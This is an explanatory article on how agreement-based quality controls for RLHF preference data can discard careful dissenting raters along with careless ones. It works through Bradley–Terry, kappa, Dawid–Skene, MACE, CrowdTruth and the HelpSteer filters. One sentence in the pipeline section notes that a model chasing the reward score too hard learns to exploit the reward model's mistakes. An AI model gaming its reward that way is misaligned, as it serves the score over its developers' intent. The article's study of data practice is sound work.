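# How quality filtering of preference data removes dissenting raters and minority preferences

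## What is preference data, and why is agreement taken as a sign of quality?

Preference data is a record of human judgments about which of two responses from a language model is better. Developers use it in the later stages of training, after a model has learned to continue passages from large amounts of text. The people who make the judgments are called raters (or annotators, labelers or workers), and a single judgment is called a preference comparison. Many raters are paid contractors, and the companies that employ them commonly use agreement to tell careful work from careless work. A rater whose answers usually match those of other raters, or of the developer's own staff, counts as reliable, and answers that match nobody else's become candidates for removal. An agreement filter is any rule that drops raters, labels or items because agreement is low. Such filters remove judgments from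 people who click without reading, but they can also remove judgments from people who read carefully and hold a view that most other raters do not share.

Developers collect preferences because many of the qualities they want can't be checked against a correct answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts asking who is president of the United States with asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, and a growing share of training relies on such checks. Developers use preferences for much of the rest, including tone, clarity, level of detail, and when to refuse. Language models now make many of these judgments, but according to Lambert, leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

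### From the rater's screen to the trained model

MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 response pairs with four raters per pair, includes the prompt "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?" *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces it with parts of two responses. In one, the model states that physical discipline is not an acceptable way to train a pet or correct its behavior. In the other, it starts to list acceptable ways. A rater reads the prompt and both responses, then either declares a tie or picks the better response and marks whether the preference is clear or slight. Other projects use other scales, some with an even number of points so that a tie is impossible. For training, developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one.

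Raters rely on instructions as well as instinct. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model that set the pattern for this kind of training, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

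Developers then use the comparisons to train a reward model, usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number rating how good a response is to a given prompt. Training adjusts the model until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty holds it near its starting point, because a model that chases the score too hard learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this stage of InstructGPT and no human labels at all. The judgment about the pet therefore reaches the finished model only through its effect on the reward model's scores. If those scores favor declining such requests, the language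 model will tend to decline them, whoever is asking. (Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. They pursue the same objective with fewer moving parts.)

### The Bradley–Terry model

The link between scores and choices comes from a much older statistical model for paired contests, such as matches between sports teams. If r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B, then

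P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. During training, the loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Confident wrong predictions produce a large loss, and the training algorithm adjusts the scores to reduce the total.

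The formula assumes a theory of why people differ, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) spells out. Every response has one fixed value on a scale shared by all raters. A rater perceives that value plus a personal bias, and picks whichever response then looks better. The difference between a rater's biases toward the two responses is drawn at random, independently for each comparison and from the same distribution for every rater. The theory therefore explains disagreement with the majority as chance, and can't account for a rater who has a reason for an unusual choice and would make it every time.

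This matters more for interpreting choices than for predicting them on average, and Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer A to B. The best-fitting gap in scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, whether all 100 are wavering with a slight lean toward A, or 70 firmly want A and 30 firmly want B. More data of the same kind does not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that comparisons of two responses cannot reveal the mix of preference types among the raters, and that rankings of at least three are necessary. A single scale also rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such cycles sometimes occur when a different attribute decides each comparison.

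### Several raters, one item

Getting more than one opinion per item is expensive, so most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each. More opinions can improve accuracy because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If each of three raters picks the right one of two answers 80% of the time, and they err independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. In OpenAI's earlier paper on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the most common answer among three labelers matched the researchers' judgments 77% of the time, compared with 72% without the vote. The answer that wins such a vote is called the majority label.

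Collecting several opinions on one item also lets researchers measure agreement. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. The InstructGPT training contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two people choosing at random would agree on half of all two-way comparisons.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Its formula is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Say two raters judge the same 100 pairs, with these results:

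| | Rater 2 picks the first response | Rater 2 picks the second response |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks the first response | 40 | 20 |
| Rater 1 picks the second response | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 70 pairs, so p_o is 0.70. Rater 1 picks the first response 60% of the time and rater 2 does so 50% of the time. If they chose at those rates without looking at the items, they would agree with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40, or 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The correction for chance lowers the score more when one answer dominates. If two raters each mark 90% of responses as harmless and agree on 85% of all responses, their kappa is only about 0.17.

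Kappa in this form compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, even when each has seen only some of the items, as is usual. Its formula is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the average disagreement between answers to the same item and D_e is the average disagreement between answers drawn at random from the whole dataset. The analyst chooses how much each kind of disagreement counts. On a graded scale, for example, "A is much better" against "B is much better" can count more than "A is slightly better" against a tie. Both measures are 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance agreement, and negative when agreement is worse than chance.

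Kappa values for open-ended preference data are low. Using a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, Zhang, Wang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. These statistics don't show why raters disagree. A kappa of 0.40 can come from two attentive people with different tastes, or from one attentive person and one who sometimes guesses.

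### Four sources of disagreement

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) surveys several schemes for classifying the causes of disagreement between raters, then proposes its own for toxic online comments. Most causes of disagreement in preference data fall into four groups.

The most obvious labeling errors come from slips and inattention. A rater presses the wrong button, skims the end of a long answer, or misses a mistake in the algebra. In the extreme case, a careless rater labels items without reading them at all.

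Unclear prompts or rating instructions produce disagreement even among attentive raters. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the model describes itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it prints a command line and waits for input. Both are fair readings of the request. Better rating instructions can reduce disagreement. In a pilot for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images as well as text, revised instructions raised the rate at which three expert raters agreed unanimously about correctness from 0.61 to 0.75.

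People's tastes differ even when the task is perfectly clear. In MultiPref, one model response to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift is 356 words long, and another is 53. Some people want the list of considerations and others want the short answer, and neither group is mistaken.

Differences of value concern what a model ought to do. The pet question is one example. Another is a MultiPref prompt asking for concepts in a video game about overthrowing the US government, where one response is a refusal and the other is an enthusiastic answer. In such cases, a rater may think the rejected response is wrong to give, as well as less pleasant to read.

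Zhang, Guo and colleagues distinguish disagreement that shrinks as raters get more time, context or expertise from disagreement that does not. Slips and misunderstandings shrink, while differences in taste and values mostly persist. In practice, a single item may involve several sources of disagreement. "Physically discipline" might suggest a tug on a leash to one rater and a beating to another, so part of the apparent conflict of values over the pet could be a conflict over wording. When three of the *Diverging Preferences* researchers independently assigned causes to the same contested examples, their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6. How much each source contributes is an empirical question, and even trained readers cannot answer it for individual items with much confidence.

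### When agreement is good evidence

When an item has one right answer, the case for trusting agreement is strong. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time, and who err independently, will agree on 82% of items with two options. At 70% accuracy they will agree on 58%, and if they are only guessing, on 50%. Because agreement rises with accuracy, a manager who doesn't have the correct answers can use agreement as a substitute. The main weakness is that raters can share the same errors. For example, if most raters favor the longer response whether or not it is correct, they will agree with each other even when they are wrong.

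When an item has no right answer and careful people split 70 to 30 on it, two careful raters drawn at random will agree 58% of the time. Two people who each get three in ten factual questions wrong would agree at the same rate. On an item with no right answer, though, an individual rater's agreement rate measures how popular their view is among the other raters, not how accurate they are. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes comparisons without an unambiguous correct answer, especially between similar outputs, and reports that low agreement complicated quality control at the company supplying the labels.

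In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labeling from 2020 to 2025. They argue that the field still treats disagreement among raters as noise to remove with majority votes or statistical models. The review covers many kinds of labeling, from hate speech to street safety, so it shows a general convention more than any one AI laboratory's practice.

Treating agreement as a sign of quality can be reasonable when a developer wants raters to apply a rule rather than give their own opinions. For example, a developer may have decided that its model should never advise hitting an animal, written that into the instructions, and hired raters to apply it. The rule then determines the right answer, and a rater who departs from it has done the job badly, whatever their own views. The InstructGPT paper acknowledges that the model reflects the researchers' preferences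 as well as the contractors', since the researchers wrote the instructions. But instructions leave many cases to the rater's judgment, and in those cases agreement again measures how popular an answer is.

### What a minority preference looks like

Suppose that three of the four raters on the pet item prefer the response that declines and one prefers the response with the list. A dataset can store this result in several ways. It can keep all four comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these alone would score the response that declines ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than the other and predict that it is preferred with probability 0.75. The dataset can instead keep the proportions, 0.75 and 0.25, as a training target, called a soft label. Or it can keep only the majority label, in which case the item pulls the predicted probability toward 1, exactly as it would if all four raters had agreed.

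When only one rater labels each item, as was usual for InstructGPT, the data can't record a split between raters. It would show that declining is better three times in four and that the list is better one time in four, with no sign in either case that anyone might object. The InstructGPT paper acknowledges that multiple labels per item could help locate disagreements, and that the average preference may be the wrong target when a text disproportionately affects a minority group.

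The fourth rater may believe that mild physical correction is a legitimate part of training a dog, may object to being lectured and think a direct question deserves a direct answer, or may have been tired and pressed the wrong key. In each case, the dataset contains only an item number, a rater number and a vote for the response with the list. A score based on agreement with the majority counts that vote against the rater regardless of the reason for it.

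## How do quality controls score raters and decide what to discard?

The fourth rater's vote on the pet item could be lost at several points. The company might never hire the rater, because a test showed that they agreed too rarely with its own staff. It might remove the rater later for failing test questions or for disagreeing too often with other raters. If the rater stays, the company can still discard the item as too contested, or keep it and record only the majority's answer. Few projects use all of these controls, but they tend to come in this order, and each applies only to the raters and votes that remain after the earlier ones.

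### Hiring tests

When OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, applicants flagged sensitive content, ranked model responses and wrote answers to delicate prompts. The researchers had labeled the same kinds of material and measured how often each applicant agreed with them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and ranking, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Applicants also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that collectively covered many groups but could not legally hire by demographic category, so it used these answers and made the final choice by judgment. It was therefore looking for people with varied backgrounds who gave similar answers. The contractors it hired to label training data later agreed with one another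 slightly less than 75% of the time, though the screening items may have been easier.

Meta set higher bars for its Llama 2 models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), one of four tests had 42 questions, covering sensitive topics, rankings and writing, and applicants had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. In another, team members first graded and ranked responses for 31 questions, and applicants had to match their preferences on more than 26. A test this short measures agreement imprecisely. If the questions are independent, an applicant who agrees with the team 90% of the time in the long run has about an 81% chance of passing. The chance falls to about 49% at 85% agreement and about 23% at 80%.

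Such tests treat the developer's own labels as the right answers, which works better when raters are applying a written policy than when they are choosing between two acceptable poems. *Eye of Judgement* (2025) describes a benchmark of Russian-language models for which a supervisor who knew the subject read a trainee's comments whenever the trainee's score differed from the reference, to see how far apart the two were. This takes more staff time, but it gives the supervisor a chance to tell a misreading from a defensible difference of opinion. Applicants rejected by any method leave no labels on the real task, so nobody can later check how their preferences would have changed the data.

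### Gold items

A gold item is a test item with a known answer, mixed in with ordinary work to check whether raters are paying attention. Even a short set is fairly effective against guessing, because someone who picks at random between two answers has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right.

Gold items work best when the answer is obvious to anyone who reads the responses, for example when one answers the question and the other is about something else. Most preference comparisons have no such obvious answer. Developers can use their own preferences as the known answers, but then the gold items test agreement with the developer as well as attention, much as the hiring tests do. Raters may also have seen the developer's preferences before they start. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, OpenAI explained the task to its labeling supplier, Scale AI,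 partly through about 100 comparisons that the researchers had labeled.

In the summarization project, OpenAI's researchers also compared raters' choices with their own, leaving out comparisons on which either the rater or the researcher was indifferent. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports agreement rates from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. The average for the reward model's training data, weighted by how much each rater contributed, was 73%. These rates depend on the difficulty of the comparisons as well as the raters' skill, so a rater who is given harder comparisons looks worse. OpenAI also tried leaving out the raters with lower agreement rates and found that it did not help.

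### Scores based on other raters' answers

Once several people have labeled the same items, a company can score the raters by comparing their answers, without knowing any correct answers in advance. It then removes everyone below a threshold, or the few with the lowest scores. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski et al., 2025) describes three scores that researchers use this way: averaged pairwise kappa, MACE and CrowdTruth. All three depend only on the pattern of answers, so a dissenter can score as low as a careless rater.

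Averaged pairwise kappa is the simplest scoring method. The analyst computes Cohen's kappa between a rater and each of the others, then takes the average. Suppose raters A and B have a kappa of 0.6 with each other, and each has a kappa of 0.1 with C. A and B both score 0.35, and C scores 0.10. The method doesn't explicitly model which labels are correct, so in effect raters are scored on how closely they match the typical rater. Agreement with a careless rater counts as much as agreement with a careful one, and disagreement on a hard item lowers the score as much as disagreement on an easy one. The method also needs pairs of raters who have labeled many of the same items, which large projects often lack.

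Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more elaborate method in 1979, for medical records in which several clinicians had assessed the same patient. Many later methods build on it. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the rater is to give each answer for each possible true answer. Suppose three raters judge whether responses are harmful, with these probabilities:

| | Answers "harmful" when the response is harmful | Answers "harmful" when the response is harmless |
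|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Rater 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Rater 3 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Rater 1 marks a response as harmless, and the other two mark it as harmful. If the response is harmful, the probability of these three answers is 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.057. If it is harmless, the probability is 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.144. If half of all responses are harmful, the probability that this one is harmful is 0.057/(0.057 + 0.144), or about 28%. Rater 1's answer outweighs the other two because those raters each mark 40% of harmless responses as harmful.

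In practice nobody knows the matrices or the true answers beforehand. The Dawid–Skene procedure therefore starts from a rough guess at the true answers, such as the share of votes on each item, and alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate each rater's error rates from the current guess. The probability that rater j gives answer a when the true answer is k is the sum of P(true answer = k) over the items to which j gave answer a, divided by the same sum over all the items that j labeled.
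2. Estimate the true answers from those error rates. For each item, P(true answer = k) is proportional to the overall frequency of k, multiplied by each rater's probability of giving the answer they gave if k is true.

The steps repeat until the numbers barely change. In the next round of the example, the response would count as 0.28 of a harmful response and 0.72 of a harmless one, so most of rater 3's answer would count as a false alarm.

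Dawid and Skene assume that every item has one true answer and that, given that answer, raters err independently. Two people who share an unusual view violate the second assumption because they will disagree with the majority on the same items. The confusion matrix is also less informative for preference comparisons than for harm labels. If the software shuffles the order of the responses, "first" and "second" indicate only position, so the matrix can capture only a rater's overall accuracy and any habit of favoring one position.

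MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, has a simpler model of error. Each rater has a competence, θ, and a personal guessing pattern, ζ. On each item the rater gives the true answer with probability θ. Otherwise the rater ignores the item and draws an answer from the guessing pattern, which might be an even split or might be "harmless" nearly every time. The probability of answer a is therefore

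θ × [1 if a is the true answer, 0 if not] + (1 − θ) × ζ(a)

A rater who has a competence of 0.8 and otherwise guesses evenly between two options is right 90% of the time. With five answer options, MACE has 5 free parameters per rater, while a full confusion matrix has 20. MACE has fewer because it makes the strong assumption that a rater who is not guessing always gives the single true answer, so it treats every other answer as a guess. Fleisig and colleagues describe this as a deliberate simplification that keeps the focus on spamming behavior. They also note that MACE normally weighs all the answers to estimate the correct labels and discards nobody, but that some dataset builders have excluded raters below a competence threshold.

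CrowdTruth, which Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty developed, allows for items with no clear answer. Its worker quality score is a product:

worker quality = agreement with the item's aggregate label × agreement with other workers

CrowdTruth represents answers as vectors and measures their similarity by the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose ten raters compare two responses and seven prefer the first. Before any weighting, each majority rater has a similarity of 0.89 with the combined answers of the other nine, and each minority rater has a similarity of 0.27. If the ten split evenly, everyone gets 0.62. CrowdTruth then gives less weight to ambiguous items and more to agreement with high-quality raters. Because raters' scores depend on each other and on the items, the program recomputes them until they stop changing.

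CrowdTruth drops the assumption that each item has one true answer, but it still assumes that a good rater resembles the other raters overall. Multiplying the two parts of the score also magnifies differences between raters. If one rater has 0.8 on both parts and another has 0.4, the second has half the agreement but a quarter of the score (0.16 against 0.64).

### Dropping contested items and merging votes

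The raters who remain will still disagree about some items. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA handled this for its public preference data. At least three raters scored each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. If the three scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people scored the response, and the team kept the three scores that agreed most. Scale AI, which managed the raters, had at least two people review each annotation. It removed annotations from raters it considered "untrusted" or who consistently had low agreement with others. Finally, the team dropped every pair for which the remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the samples.

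Suppose the first three scores for a response are 4, 4 and 1, and two extra raters give 3 and 0. The team uses the extra scores to find a cluster of similar ones, so it keeps 4, 4 and 3. These pass the final test easily, and the released average of 3.7 doesn't show that two of the five raters thought the response was poor.

Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 after better guidelines, reviews and removals, and then to 0.791 after the final step deleted the largest disagreements. Clearer instructions may partly explain the first increase, but the second follows almost automatically from the deletions. Munir and colleagues criticize agreement statistics in general on these grounds, since removing divergent raters or labels can produce a high score. Wang and colleagues used the filter because their early experiments suggested that agreement was crucial for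 training, and they acknowledged that some of the differences they removed came from subjectivity or individual preference.

The project excluded about half of its annotations. Each sample had 3.41 raters on average. If that figure describes the data before filtering, keeping three scores per response and dropping 10% of samples would remove only about a fifth of the annotations. Most of the loss must then have come from the supplier's reviews, the removal of raters, and other steps for which the team gives no breakdown. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues confirm that the original release left out high-disagreement samples. They later released the individual annotations, including those for the excluded samples, with help from the dataset's creators.

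NVIDIA used a similar filter for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger dataset with more than 40,000 samples and over 6,400 raters. Raters compared two responses on a scale from −3 (the first much better) to +3 (the second much better), with no zero. If any rater judged that neither response was valid, the team removed the sample. Otherwise they kept the three most similar answers, and dropped the sample if even these differed by more than 2, reasoning that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important. They then averaged the three answers, rounded to the nearest whole number, and excluded samples that rounded to zero from reward model training.

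Under these rules, the reward model trains only on samples where the three retained raters all prefer the same response. Three answers that fall on both sides of the scale can pass the filter only if each is −1 or +1, since −2 and +1 are too far apart. Any such mixture averages to plus or minus one third, which rounds to zero, so the sample is left out of training.

Other projects keep the item and merge the votes. Zhang and colleagues describe taking the majority label as standard in training reward models. If there is no majority, a project can add another rater, ask an expert to decide, or have the raters discuss the item until they agree. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle sensitive information, has at least two annotations for each training item and three for each test item, and its creators sought more when there was no clear majority. Extra votes can correct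 a rater's mistake. But they also tend to produce a majority eventually on an item that divides people 55 to 45, and that majority doesn't show that anyone in the minority was careless. Asking an expert to decide avoids the vote count but assumes that the expert's answer is the true one.

### Using models to check raters

Language models can now do some of this checking. In *PrivacyAlign*, raters had to explain every judgment in their own words. A language model, Qwen3.6-27B, then scored how specific each explanation was and flagged poor ones. If a rater had many flags, a person reviewed their work. If the reviewer confirmed the problem, the project removed the rater and all of their annotations. Unlike the agreement scores above, this check assesses the explanation, so a rater with an unpopular view can in principle pass by explaining it well.

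Models can also serve as a second set of raters. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the preferences of eight high-scoring reward models with the human labels in Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. All eight models disagreed with the human label in 7.1% of cases, and only one to three agreed in another 18.7%. Together, these cases made up about 39% of the harmlessness comparisons and 21% of the helpfulness comparisons.

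The team then drew 40 comparisons from each level of agreement and had three people relabel them. Where none of the eight models agreed with the original label and the new majority also rejected it, the researchers attributed 64% of the cases to plain mislabeling and 18% to subjective questions or to differing criteria and thresholds. They used these findings to build an automatic cleaning method that reverses every label none of the eight models agrees with, removes harmlessness comparisons with low agreement because both responses are often bad, and keeps the rest, including many subjective cases. This is more selective than removing every comparison with low agreement, which they also tested, but it still reverses some labels that reflected a rater's taste.

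A committee of models is also less independent than it looks, because reward models learn from earlier preference data. Yeh and colleagues name UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, as a typical source. When a committee's models are trained on UltraFeedback, whether a human rater's label is kept can depend on how well it matches GPT-4's preferences. The researchers report that a language model trained on their cleaned data won or tied 77% of comparisons with one trained on the original data, but GPT-4o judged those comparisons.

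### How common is filtering?

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, give the broadest recent figures. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers, published from 2018 to 2025 at major conferences and in a journal on natural language processing. The shares of tasks for which papers reported each practice were:

| | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
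|---|---|---|
| Filtering or quality control after collection | 28.1% | 23.9% |
| Majority vote | 14.1% | 12.0% |
| Expert adjudication | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Soft labels | 0.4% | 0.6% |

The papers described no way of resolving disagreement for about three-quarters of the tasks, including those that used simple averages or had one rater per item. Of the remaining tasks, just over half used majority voting and about 2% used soft labels. Among papers that used crowdworkers, 72% of those on subjective and social topics, such as hate speech and humor, reported filtering or validating the annotations, compared with 62.5% of the others.

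These rates reflect only what papers report, and many researchers may filter without mentioning it. The filtering category is also broad, covering failed attention checks and faulty items as well as low agreement. Human coders who read the same papers agreed on this category only 66% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.19. Only about 13% of the tasks involved comparisons or preferences, so the survey provides little evidence about preference data. Fleisig and colleagues describe filtering raters by their labeling behavior as still common, citing a 2024 study of annotation quality by Klie and colleagues.

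### What developers leave out

Much less is public about the data behind the leading commercial models. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the documentation for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. One of its ten questions was whether the company had filtered its human preference data, and by what criteria. Companies mostly explained what they had asked raters to do, but said little about how they selected and trained raters or filtered the data. Information about how human feedback was collected was especially lacking in the more recent documents. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data in 2025, according to Wang and colleagues.

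Buyers of preference data may not know everything their suppliers do. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters managed by Scale AI tended to give firm preferences, while those managed by a second supplier, Translated, more often gave slight ones. Wang and colleagues could only suggest that Scale AI might have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments, or that Translated's raters might have had easier prompts.

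Discarded labels are regularly lost over time, as Fleisig and colleagues found when they looked for datasets for their study of filtering. They needed datasets that had kept both multiple answers per item and the answers of known spammers, so they asked researchers who had reported removing spammers for the unfiltered data. Of the 22 datasets they considered, only two met their requirements.

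## Why can an agreement score mistake a dissenter for a careless rater?

Suppose ten raters each judge the same 100 comparisons. Eight share one view of what makes a response good, and two share another. For example, the two might want a direct answer where the eight want a refusal. The two groups prefer the same response on 60 comparisons and different responses on the other 40. All ten raters read carefully, but each accidentally records the opposite of what they meant on 5% of comparisons.

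On the 40 contested items, the majority label is nearly always the answer the eight majority raters prefer. They tie or lose only if at least three of them slip on the same item, which happens on about one contested item in 200. A majority rater therefore matches the majority label about 95% of the time. A dissenter matches it on 57 of the 60 shared items but only 2 of the 40 contested ones, where they pick the majority's answer by mistake, for a total of 59%.

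An eleventh rater shares the majority's view but clicks at random on four items in five. This rater matches the majority label with probability 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.59.

| | Matches on 60 shared items | Matches on 40 contested items | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rater | 57 | 38 | 95% |
| Dissenter | 57 | 2 | 59% |
| Careless rater | about 35 | about 24 | 59% |

A cut-off at 70% removes both the dissenters and the careless rater. The careless rater has a slightly better chance of staying, because random clicking makes the score vary more. On 100 items, the careless rater reaches 70% by luck one or two times in a hundred, and a dissenter almost never does.

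Some careless raters easily pass an agreement check. Fleisig and colleagues point out that someone who always gives the most common answer can reach fairly high agreement on a subjective task. If 80% of the majority labels in a project are "harmless," a rater who clicks "harmless" every time agrees with the majority 80% of the time without reading anything.

### Reducing a rater's weight

A project can keep every rater but give low scorers less influence. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) notes that most methods for combining crowdworkers' labels, including plain majority voting, are weighted votes. A standard weight is the log-odds that the rater is right, w = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rater's score. A majority rater scored at 0.95 gets a weight of 2.94 and a dissenter scored at 0.59 gets 0.36, so the dissenter's vote counts about an eighth as much. On a contested item, the two dissenters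 hold 20% of the votes but only 3% of the total weight. ITU (2023), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes a related method for picture-quality tests as "soft rejection."

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, trace the log-odds weight to a 1982 result by Nitzan and Paroush. They showed that no other rule makes fewer mistakes when each item has one correct answer, the two answers are equally likely beforehand, the raters' accuracies are known, and their errors are independent. The first and last conditions don't hold for the dissenters. Judged against the majority label, the two dissenters are both "wrong" on about 36 of the 100 items, while independent errors at the same rate would coincide on about 17.

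Berend and Kontorovich also analyze a less extreme weight, p − ½, for cases where the accuracies are poorly known. This weight would give a dissenter a fifth of a majority rater's influence. Under either formula, if more than half the items were contested, a dissenter's score would fall below 50% and the weight would turn negative, so a dissenter's vote for one response would count as evidence for the other.

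### One true label per item

These methods confuse dissenting raters with careless ones because they assume that each item has one true label. They therefore count any other answer as an error, even when it reflects a consistent second view.

MACE, for example, treats every answer as either the true one or a guess. If we take the majority labels as the truth and guesses are split evenly between two options, a score of 59% implies a competence of 0.18, because 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.59. That is about right for the careless rater, who read only a fifth of the items. For a dissenter with the same score, it implies 82 guesses out of 100, even though the dissenter read every item.

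The raw answers do contain some evidence that distinguishes dissenters from careless raters. The two dissenters agree with each other on 90.5% of items, exactly as often as two majority raters do, while two careless raters of the kind described would agree on about 52%. A model that assumes one true label and independent errors has no parameter for this pattern.

Tian and Zhu (2012) warned in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought* that a single reference answer can make workers look unreliable merely because they hold a different but reasonable view. Their model allows a task to have several groups of valid answers, but it still assumes that reliable workers agree with many others, so a rater who often lands in a small group gets a lower score. On the contested items here, the dissenters are a group of two against a majority of eight.

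*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated a larger version of the same situation, with 150 raters split 80/20 into two groups and 500 items, each with two possible labels and five ratings. The simulation varied the share of items on which the groups disagreed and the amount of random labeling. As the share of divisive items rose, majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two related models kept recovering the majority's answers but recovered fewer of the minority's.

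The models also gave inaccurate estimates of the raters' competence. Across the simulations, MACE's estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with the true values, compared with 0.81 for NUTMEG, a model that receives each rater's group as an input and estimates a separate true label for each group. Ivey and colleagues conclude that someone using the older models could mistake good raters who systematically disagree for bad ones. The researchers built the two groups into the simulations, so the results don't show how common such groups are.

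Real raters rarely divide into two distinct groups. They may agree about what makes a post offensive, for instance, but disagree about how offensive it must be to count as "hateful". A rater with an unusually low threshold would then appear to make many errors, all in the same direction.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) looked for signs of this in HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. For posts that divided workers between "hateful" and "offensive," the researchers compared the highlights of pairs who had chosen different labels. In 58% of these pairs, at least half of the words highlighted by either worker were highlighted by both, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was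 0.59, compared with 0.57 for pairs who had chosen the same label, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Inattention is a poor explanation for that result, since people who skim would be unlikely to pick out the same words. But with three workers per post, the researchers could not rule out that some disagreements came from misreading. They also could not tell whether the different thresholds came from cultural background or personal interpretation.

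### Higher agreement without better data

The ten careful raters form 45 pairs. In 29 of these pairs, both raters hold the same view and agree on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²). In the other 16, a majority rater and a dissenter agree on 90.5% of the shared items and 9.5% of the contested ones, or 58.1% overall. The average agreement across all 45 pairs is 79%.

Removing the two dissenters raises average agreement to 0.905. If both answers are equally common, kappa rises from 0.58 to 0.81. The remaining eight raters still make mistakes on 5% of items, as they did before. If the two removed raters had been careless like the eleventh, agreement would have risen from 0.78 to the same 0.905. A rise in agreement therefore cannot by itself show that the data improved.

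Rules that select individual votes can raise agreement even further. Suppose five people each choose between two responses and the project keeps the three most similar votes. At least three of the five votes must be identical, so the kept votes always agree, even if all five people clicked at random.

Before HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA had used much the same filter on an earlier dataset. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences, 0.843 after keeping the three most similar votes and dropping the items with the widest splits, and 0.878 after also dropping the items that averaged out to zero. No rater changed an answer, yet the paper presents the final figure as a sign of good reliability. That figure measures how similar the remaining votes are. The raw figure is a better guide to how far a new group of raters would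 agree.

Showing that the data improved requires evidence other than the agreement score. Wang and colleagues have such evidence for the earlier HelpSteer2 ratings. They trained the same base model on several datasets and tested how often the resulting reward models preferred the better response on a benchmark. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, compared with 66.1% for the one trained on its predecessor, a dataset with only one rater per response. But the prompts, responses and instructions had also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

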